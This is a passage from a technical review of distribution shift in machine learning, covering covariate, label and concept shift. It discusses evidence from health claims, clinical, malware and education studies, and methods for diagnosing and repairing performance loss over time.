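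R² was 0.75 for the comparison over time and 0.84 for the constructed covariate shift, but between 0.04 and 0.51 for the five comparisons between places. This makes sense because a model that has learned the old relationship better has also learned the new one better if P(Y|X) stays the same, but if it has changed, some of what the better model learned is now wrong.

However, the share of concept shift predicts R² only roughly. Among the five comparisons between places, the taxi data had both the largest share of concept shift and the highest R². *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a linear trend across 15 tabular tasks, with larger losses where the class frequencies had changed more. The two results may be compatible, because tasks that are easy in one dataset tend to be easy in the other, even if the best model differs. After a suspected concept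 shift, comparing candidate models on a small set of current labelled cases is safer than trusting their old ranking.

### Health insurance claims, 2015 to 2020

In the broadest study of change over time, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used the records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes over the following three months: 100 diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 types of procedure. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on data from that year and one on data from the year before, then tested both on unseen cases from that year. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant.

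They found a shift in 98 of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, or 9.7%. Sixty-two of these were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted health care. So in a normal year, a year-old model was usually about as good as a new one. The comparisons could still miss slow drift that adds up over several years, because each covers only two neighbouring years.

Like the Temporal Transfer Ratio, this test measures what retraining can recover. It therefore finds nothing if patients just become harder to predict, and it is more sensitive to changes in labelling than to changes in inputs. Ji and colleagues also tried the more common approach of checking whether the old model's score fell from one year to the next. This flagged 72 combinations, but only 37 of them were among the 98. For example, it missed a shift in colonoscopies in 2020 because the 2019 model's AUC had gone up, even though a newly trained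 model did much better still.

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the combinations had at least one affected group of patients. This probably overstates the drift, because their method can use the outcome itself to define a group. Suppose the newer model gives 50-year-olds slightly higher risks only because of sampling noise. It will then look better on 50-year-olds who fell ill, in both old and new data, even though nothing has changed. Comparing two models trained on random halves of the same year's data would show how often this happens.

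#### Three kinds of cause

Ji and colleagues did not sort all 98 shifts by type, but they investigated some. In 2018, many laboratories adopted a new formula for estimating kidney function, and results went into the records under a different name. A model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result was not under the old name. The researchers call this label shift, since the outcome's frequency changed. In the terms used here it is also concept shift, as when a diagnosis code used as the label is redefined. When the researchers merged the six versions of the outcome into one, its frequency stayed at around 2.5% to 3.1%, and the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well, with an AUC of about 0.91.

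Other shifts came from changes in care. In 2019, the share of patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35% overall, and from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. The researchers attribute this to Medicare having stopped paying for such consultations. In 2016, the share of patients receiving nursing care rose from 0.35% to 0.89% overall, and from 16% to 55% among those who had left a nursing facility in the past 30 days. Changes this large within a group are strong signs of concept shift.

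Ji and colleagues suspected a change in inputs in 2020. They trained a domain classifier on April to December of 2019 and 2020, and found 781 features whose frequency had changed. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments had fallen, and telemedicine had grown. Claims for diabetes fell too, but prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, so many people with diabetes had evidently stopped going to routine appointments. Missed appointments change P(X), but they can also change P(Y|X), because a record with no recent visits became a weaker sign of health. We therefore can't just add the 62 shifts in 2020 to the total for covariate shift.

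### Clinical risk models

Many clinical studies measure a decline in model performance without separating the effect of changed inputs from that of changed labelling. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, every model lost performance over time, from logistic regression to XGBoost. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* reports that models of cardiovascular risk performed worse the further patients were in time from the reference years of 1999–2000, with larger declines for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. Older patients, new treatments and new coding habits could all produce these results.

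*Validation is not enough* sorts declines into categories, but these don't separate changes in inputs from changes in labelling. Its "population drift" includes changes in both the kinds of patient and the frequency of the outcome, and its "workflow-induced drift" includes changes in what a recorded value means.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* uses intensive-care records from Silesia, in Poland, covering 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Even so, a model from the earlier years still ranked later patients well, and its main error was to overestimate their risk of death. The researchers explain that the changes in individual associations partly cancelled out.

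They call this "level drift", as opposed to "structural drift", in which the relative importance of the predictors changes so much that the model needs refitting. Level drift is still concept shift, because the same kind of patient now has a different risk of death, but it is a mild form. Re-estimating a single number, the baseline risk, can correct it. When there are two classes, label shift has this effect because it changes every patient's odds by the same factor, but a general improvement in care could do the same. A team that monitors only AUC could easily miss level drift, because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked.

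### Malware and student models

Malware researchers disagree about which type of shift matters most. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) says it is extremely difficult to determine how much error comes from each type, and follows the computer security custom of calling them all concept drift. Two 2025 papers take opposite positions, which they assume rather than measure. *ADAPT* treats real drift, a change in P(Y|X), as the main problem because malware keeps changing its behaviour. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* treats P(Y|X) as fixed and change over time as resembling covariate shift.

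Both could be right, because they may have different inputs in mind. If X is the whole program, its label rarely changes. An app that stole passwords in 2016 still counts as malware. But a detector receives only certain features, such as which system functions the app calls. If criminals learn to imitate ordinary apps, features that used to indicate a harmless app will appear in malware more often, so P(Y|X) changes for those features, as it did for colour in the coloured digits example. New malware can also have combinations of features that never occurred before, so there is no old labelling to compare with.

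*LAMDA* (2025) tests four common types of detector on a collection of Android apps from 2016 to 2025 and reports a sharp drop in performance between 2016 and 2017. The paper calls this strong concept drift, but new kinds of app could also have caused the drop without any change in labelling.

The same problem affects the study of educational software by Lee, Frenk and colleagues. They trained models to predict whether students would answer the next question correctly, using data from the five school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. To keep the training sets equal in size, they drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year. Every model did worse on later years. AUC fell by around 0.03 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a simple model with about 2,000 parameters, and by around 0.17 for the largest model, which had 12.4 million parameters and treated each exercise as a separate input.

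Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to concept drift, by which they mean pure concept shift, but their design cannot show this. The platform had 437,500 students in 2020–21 and only 50,896 in 2023–24, so the mix of students may have changed a great deal. The share of correct answers also fell from 72.8% to 66.0% over the five years. The largest model could have performed worse simply because some exercises were rare in its training year, which would be a problem of unfamiliar inputs.

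*Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026), a paper on prediction from linked database tables, still treats worse results from models with earlier training cut-offs as confirmation of concept drift. But a model with an earlier cut-off also has less training data, so it could do worse even if nothing had drifted. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) defines temporal shift as covariate, label and concept shift occurring together, which is often realistic but leaves open how much each contributes.

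### Do images and text drift differently from tables?

Liu and colleagues argue that concept shift is more common in tables than in images or text. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the picture contains almost everything that determines the label, and P(Y|X) can't change much. A table often leaves out things that affect the outcome, like job security in the loan example, and concept shift can occur when these change.

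The reasoning is sound, but WhyShift cannot confirm the difference because it contains only tabular data, all from economics and transport. Even these data include clear exceptions. The change in inputs was the main factor in all four of the larger losses over time, in five of the seven larger losses for accident models trained in Florida, and in eight of the eleven for those trained in Minnesota.

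The most direct evidence about images is the satellite-picture test by Cai and colleagues. With ordinary training, the entire drop in performance came from changes in image features, consistent with the argument. With training that made the two periods look alike to the network, most of the drop came from changes in labelling, although the pictures and labels were the same in both cases. So even for images, the share attributed to labelling depends on how much of the picture's information the network keeps.

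Image labels can also change when different people assign them, as with the experts who outlined lesions on the brain scans Gordaliza and colleagues studied.

For text, most of the evidence concerns the total loss in performance. Wild-Time, an influential benchmark from 2022, arranged images, news, scientific abstracts and hospital records by date and measured how much worse models did on later data, but it did not separate the causes of these losses. Ji and colleagues point out that, for the hospital records, it compared a model's scores in earlier and later periods, an approach that often disagreed with their own test. Iovine and colleagues similarly criticise most benchmarks of this kind for offering only snapshots of performance at different times.

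Holzinger and Colletti note that topics, categories and ratings often become more or less common in text collected over many years. This suggests that changes in inputs and class frequencies are widespread, but the decay they measured in product reviews and scientific abstracts could have other causes. If reviewers become more generous, the same words go with more stars. If an archive splits a subject category in two, the same abstract gets a new label. For a question-answering language model, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election even though the input is the same. This is concept shift, and more detail about the wording would not prevent it. Adding the date to the input would turn it into a change in inputs, but a model trained before the election would still not know the answer.

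An analyst can ask how much of what determines the label is in the input, and whether the labelling rule has stayed the same, rather than going by the type of data. A chest X-ray is an image that leaves out most of what determines whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, while a table that contains a kidney measurement is enough to determine whether that measurement is below 60. The labelling rule can change without anyone editing it. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026), a static percentile threshold defined the positive class, but the practical meaning of that class changed with conditions on the railway. The researchers link the fall in performance to this change. They also found that the weather data had drifted, but concluded that this did not establish why the models that used weather did worse in other months.

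## Choosing a response once the cause is known

Cai and colleagues designed DISDE to help people choose a repair for each part of the loss. If familiar but difficult cases have become more common, they suggest reweighting the old data. If the new cases were rare or absent before, they suggest labelling some of them and retraining. If the labelling has changed, they suggest collecting new labels or adding input variables. They tried all three repairs on their census data.

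| Constructed shift | Repair | Accuracy on the new population, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with too many people aged 25 or under | Reweight the existing data | 69% | 80% |
| Training data with only people aged 25 or under | Train on more people, of all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Trained in West Virginia without education, used in Maryland | Add education to the inputs | 61% | 70% |

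Each repair helped, but these were easy cases, and the Maryland repair simply put back the variable that the researchers had withheld. The researchers describe only the repair that fits each diagnosis, so the results don't show that a different repair would have done worse. All the data came from 2018, so none of the shifts was a change over time.

### When familiar inputs change in frequency

Importance weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit well at every input. In the example of a straight line fitted to a curve, each old data point with an input of 2 gets a weight of 4.5. With enough data, the weighting reduces the line's squared error on the new mix of inputs from 0.49 to 0.19.

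Changing a model's weights won't improve its predictions if it already predicts as well as its inputs allow. The bank then needs more informative inputs, or it can send the hard cases to a loan officer.

Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb estimates by dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight. If freelancers go from 1% to 50% of applicants, each old freelancer gets a weight of 50, and 10,000 old loans are worth only about 400 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the old labels are still right. If freelancers now default more often than before, it makes the model rely more heavily on outdated outcomes.

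Label shift can be corrected without retraining. With two classes, the correction multiplies the predicted odds of a class by its new overall odds divided by its old overall odds. In the invented loan figures, the overall default rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, so the factor is about 1.91. It turns the old default rates of 5% and 30% into 9.1% and 45%, which are the correct rates under label shift. But the overall rate also rises to 17.5% under the pure covariate shift, where the old rates are still correct, so the same adjustment would make both of them wrong.

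### When inputs are new

Reweighting the old data can't help with a kind of case they don't contain. The bank needs outcomes for some of these cases, and how many it needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants. For example, with 400 labelled loans to freelancers instead of 100, the standard error of their default rate falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.3.

The domain classifier can help decide what data to collect. When Cai and colleagues trained only on young people, age was the most important feature in their domain classifier, which suggested surveying older people. They instead added data from people of all ages, so they didn't test whether targeted sampling would have been cheaper.

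The main limit is time, because the bank has to wait up to 24 months for complete outcomes.

### When the labelling has changed

**Fresh labels** are the most direct response, and some are worth more than others. Liu and colleagues looked for the inputs where the labelling had changed most between California and Puerto Rico in their income task. Their method has three steps:

1. Weight the labelled data from both places towards the shared distribution, so that the comparison covers inputs common to both.
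2. Train one model on the Californian labels and another on the Puerto Rican labels.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how far apart the two models' outputs are, and pick out the branches with large gaps.

The gaps were largest for college-educated people in management, business, education and similar jobs. The researchers then added 250 Puerto Rican examples to a training set of 20,000 Californians, drawing them either at random or only from this group. Across five kinds of model, the examples from this group were more effective than the random ones. The researchers published the accuracies only as a chart and called the result preliminary.

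Targeting also takes more labelled data than the trial suggests, because finding the region requires labels from the new population. The researchers had labels for 4,000 people from each new location. A team with no current labels would have to start with a random sample, then use it to decide where to collect more.

**Dropping old data** removes outdated labels but leaves fewer examples. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) compared several training sets on 8 synthetic datasets and 10 small real ones. The table shows the AUC on later periods for CatBoost and LightGBM, two popular decision-tree methods.

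| Training data | CatBoost, synthetic | LightGBM, synthetic | CatBoost, real | LightGBM, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All periods, without dates | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| All periods, with the date as an input | 0.730 | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| Latest period only | 0.684 | 0.662 | 0.752 | 0.706 |

Using only the latest period worked better than pooling all the data without dates on the synthetic data, where the shifts were stronger, but clearly worse on the real data. Keeping the old data and adding the date was at least as good as either alternative in all four columns. Dropping the old data would probably hurt performance less with millions of cases per period than it did here.

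After covariate shift, similarity to current cases is a good guide to which old cases to keep. It is a poor guide after concept shift, when the link between inputs and labels has changed. *TabDivER* (2026), a paper on choosing examples for tabular models, points out that old cases can then look similar to current ones and still have outdated labels.

**Adding a missing variable**, such as job security in the loan example, can work when the labelling changed only because an unrecorded variable changed. But the bank also needs that variable for its old loans, and it can't easily ask borrowers from 2013 how secure their jobs were. Liu and colleagues were able to go back to the census records for English proficiency.

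Which variable helps also depends on the shift. English proficiency helped with Puerto Rico but made no significant difference with South Dakota, where concept shift also caused most of the loss. If information is missing because of a recording fault, the bank should repair the records before retraining.

### Can a better training algorithm replace the diagnosis?

Ye and colleagues tested whether one training algorithm could cope with both kinds of shift, which would make the choice of repair matter less. In *OoD-Bench* (2022), they compared ordinary training with 15 alternatives on four image datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. On each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was more than one standard error above that of ordinary training, −1 if it was more than one below, and 0 otherwise. No alternative had a positive total on both groups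 of datasets.

The table includes five of the alternatives. RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, and MMD makes features similar across the training datasets. VREx penalises differences in loss between those datasets, while GroupDRO concentrates on the dataset with the highest loss. IRM is the invariance method that Reddy and colleagues also tested.

| Algorithm | Diversity shift: average accuracy | Score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation shift: score |
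|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |

The scores can mislead because they ignore how large a difference is. MMD earned a point on PACS for beating ordinary training by 81.7% to 81.5%, but its average over the four diversity-shift datasets was lower than ordinary training's. The positive scores of VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. No algorithm won by much on NICO or on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

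Ye and colleagues also used small networks, with 18 layers for most datasets and an even simpler design for Colored MNIST, partly because they expected larger networks to narrow the gaps between algorithms. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, they chose each algorithm's settings using data from the test environment, which a team in practice could do only with current labels. They used other selection rules for the remaining datasets, so averages across datasets mix results obtained under different rules.

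In most later benchmarks, no special algorithm wins consistently. Helli and colleagues summarise three of them. TableShift tested 19 kinds of model on tabular data, Wild-Tab tested 10 training techniques on three large tabular regression datasets, and in Wild-Time none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training. In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found that ensembles of decision trees were competitive on new data in six of seven settings, but lost about as much accuracy as other models. Choosing hyperparameters with labelled data from the new population helped both these ensembles and methods that train for the worst case. These benchmarks date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't cover the newest models.

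### Methods that use the order of time

Most of these algorithms treat periods as unordered datasets. Other methods use the dates, and each needs an assumption about how the future will follow from the past.

#### Weighting past periods

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, propose a method called RIDER that gives each past period its own weight. They assume that, after the analyst has dealt with trends and seasons, the remaining drift consists of many small random changes that can affect both inputs and labels. They also assume that the similarity between two periods depends only on how far apart they are. The expected extra loss in the next period is then proportional to

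E[(W_next − Σₖ βₖWₖ)²] + Σₖ βₖ²rₖ

βₖ is the weight on the period k steps back, and the weights add up to 1. Each W is a random factor that makes some cases more or less common in that period than in the long run. The ratio rₖ compares sampling noise with drift and is large when a period has few cases. The first term is therefore the mismatch between the weighted past and the future, and the second is the cost of relying on small samples.

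Pooling all the data is best when sampling noise dominates. When drift dominates, the best weights concentrate on the latest period or decline exponentially with age, depending on how the random changes persist. Most cases are in between. Suppose there are two past periods, with 900 cases in the older and 100 in the newer. W has a variance of 1, and its correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring periods and 0.25 between periods two apart. If r is 1 for the newer period and 1/9 for the older, the formula puts about 41% of the weight on the newer period, compared with 10% under pooling.

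Jeong and colleagues tested RIDER on the Yearbook portraits by retraining the final layers of 11 existing models. Accuracy after 1970 rose for 10 of them, for example from 80.9% to 84.0% for the model with ordinary training. Their table compares the retrained models with the originals but not with models whose final layers were retrained on equally weighted data, so part of the gain may come from the retraining itself. In predicting the volatility of 15 stock indices, RIDER beat equal weights and a ten-week window but did no better than ordinary exponential weights.

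A test with New York taxi rides shows that the latest data aren't always the most useful. The task was to predict journey times in late December 2022 from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021. RIDER estimated each year's weight by comparing its November with November 2022. It usually gave 2020 no weight, and gave 2019 slightly more than 2021, probably because of the pandemic. It predicted better when it compared travel speeds, which reflect the labels, than when it compared only trip distances.

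The assumption of random drift fails when there is a steady trend. If a default rate rises every month, next month's rate is higher than any weighted average of past rates, so the analyst has to model the trend first.

#### Covariate shift first, then concept shift

In their paper on forecasting, Zhao and colleagues propose a method called ShifTS. It deals with the two kinds of change in order:

1. Rescale each recent stretch of data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
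2. During training, look for patterns in the other variables, before and during the forecast period, that have a consistent link with the target. Combine them into a new variable.
3. Train the model to predict this variable as well as the target, since its future values won't be available in use.
4. Use the predicted variable to improve the forecast, then undo the rescaling.

The first step assumes that the recent average and spread will carry over into the forecast period. The second assumes that links which were stable during training will stay stable.

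ShifTS reduced the average squared error of iTransformer, a recent forecasting model, by about 5% to 15% on six datasets covering flu-like illness, exchange rates and electricity transformers. The table shows how much each of the two stages contributed for an older model, Crossformer.

| Squared error | Flu-like illness | Exchange rates | Transformers, hourly (1) | Transformers, hourly (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
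| Ordinary training | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| Rescaling only | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Rescaling alone achieved at least 95% of the improvement on every dataset. This is good evidence for trying it first, but weaker evidence that covariate shift was the main problem, because rescaling can also correct some concept shift. For example, if sales double at every price, a model that predicts sales from price faces a concept shift, yet rescaling the sales figures corrects much of it. Zhao and colleagues also left out datasets with little drift, where there would be less to gain, and they give no theoretical guarantee.

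#### Learning to extrapolate drift

TabPFN is a neural network, trained on millions of artificial datasets, that reads a whole labelled table and predicts new rows without further training. Helli and colleagues trained a version called Drift-Resilient TabPFN on about 31 million artificial datasets that change over time. A random causal graph generates each dataset, and a second random graph takes the date as input and changes the strength of a few of the causal links. This training builds in the assumption that real drift also comes from a few changing links and follows a pattern the network can continue into the future.

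On later periods in the synthetic datasets, the AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative. On the real datasets it was 0.822 against 0.820, which is well within the reported uncertainty. The overall improvement from 0.786 to 0.832 combines the two groups, so it is weak evidence of improvement under real drift. Accuracy on the real data rose more clearly, from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies.

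The method suits only small and medium-sized tables. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that nobody can inspect its assumptions or edit them for a particular feature. A bank that knows a new law will affect only one kind of loan has no direct way to build that into the model.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested the drift-resilient version on 14 datasets. It did not make up for the lost accuracy, and it made results worse on three datasets, including PACS. Most of these shifts were between image styles, groups or places, so the test mainly shows what happens when the assumption about time doesn't apply. There are newer models of this type, and *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites both TabPFN-3.5 and a method that adjusts such models' predictions for label shift. But Nguyen and colleagues note that the standard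 TabPFN and its rival TabICL still rely on new cases coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Checking the repair on a later period

The fairest test uses data from a period that was not used for the diagnosis or the repair. A team can train the repaired model on data up to one date, choose its settings on the next period and test it once on the period after that. Testing on held-out cases from the training period can favour the wrong model. On the real datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had a lower AUC than the best standard version on such cases (0.887 against 0.894), but a slightly higher one on later cases.

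The team should compare the repaired model with the old one and with a model retrained in the ordinary way on the same labels. Otherwise, it may credit the diagnosis with a gain that any retraining would have produced. The team also needs enough labelled cases to measure the difference in accuracy. If two models' predictions differ on 10% of cases, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 2 percentage points with 250 labelled cases and 1 point with 1,000.

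If the diagnosis is wrong, the repair often leaves the error unchanged even when it is carried out correctly. In the earlier example with groups A and B, suppose the labels of B changed but the analyst blames the inputs. The mix of inputs has not changed, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the error at 0.28. A model trained on current labels would reach 0.08, which shows that the diagnosis was wrong. If the mix changed but the analyst blames the labelling and discards the old data, the error also stays at 0.28, and no other model would do better.

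Running DISDE again can show that a repair has only moved the loss from one term to another, as happened with the satellite-image network trained to make the two periods look alike. If a team adds a variable to explain a change in labelling, the labelling term should shrink. If it doesn't, the team has probably added the wrong variable.

When labels for the later period are slow to arrive, an alarm based on inputs can give an early warning. Nguyen and colleagues propose one called CALD for models like TabPFN. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on a new batch while keeping them accurate on some labelled old cases. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, but the model can achieve both when the new cases are very different, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm. CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful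 shifts, but it can't detect a pure concept shift because the inputs don't change.

A repair can also work in the first period after it is made and become less effective in the next. If a newly trained model still has low error while the repaired model gets worse, the labelling is probably still changing, and the team needs a regular supply of new labels instead of a single correction.
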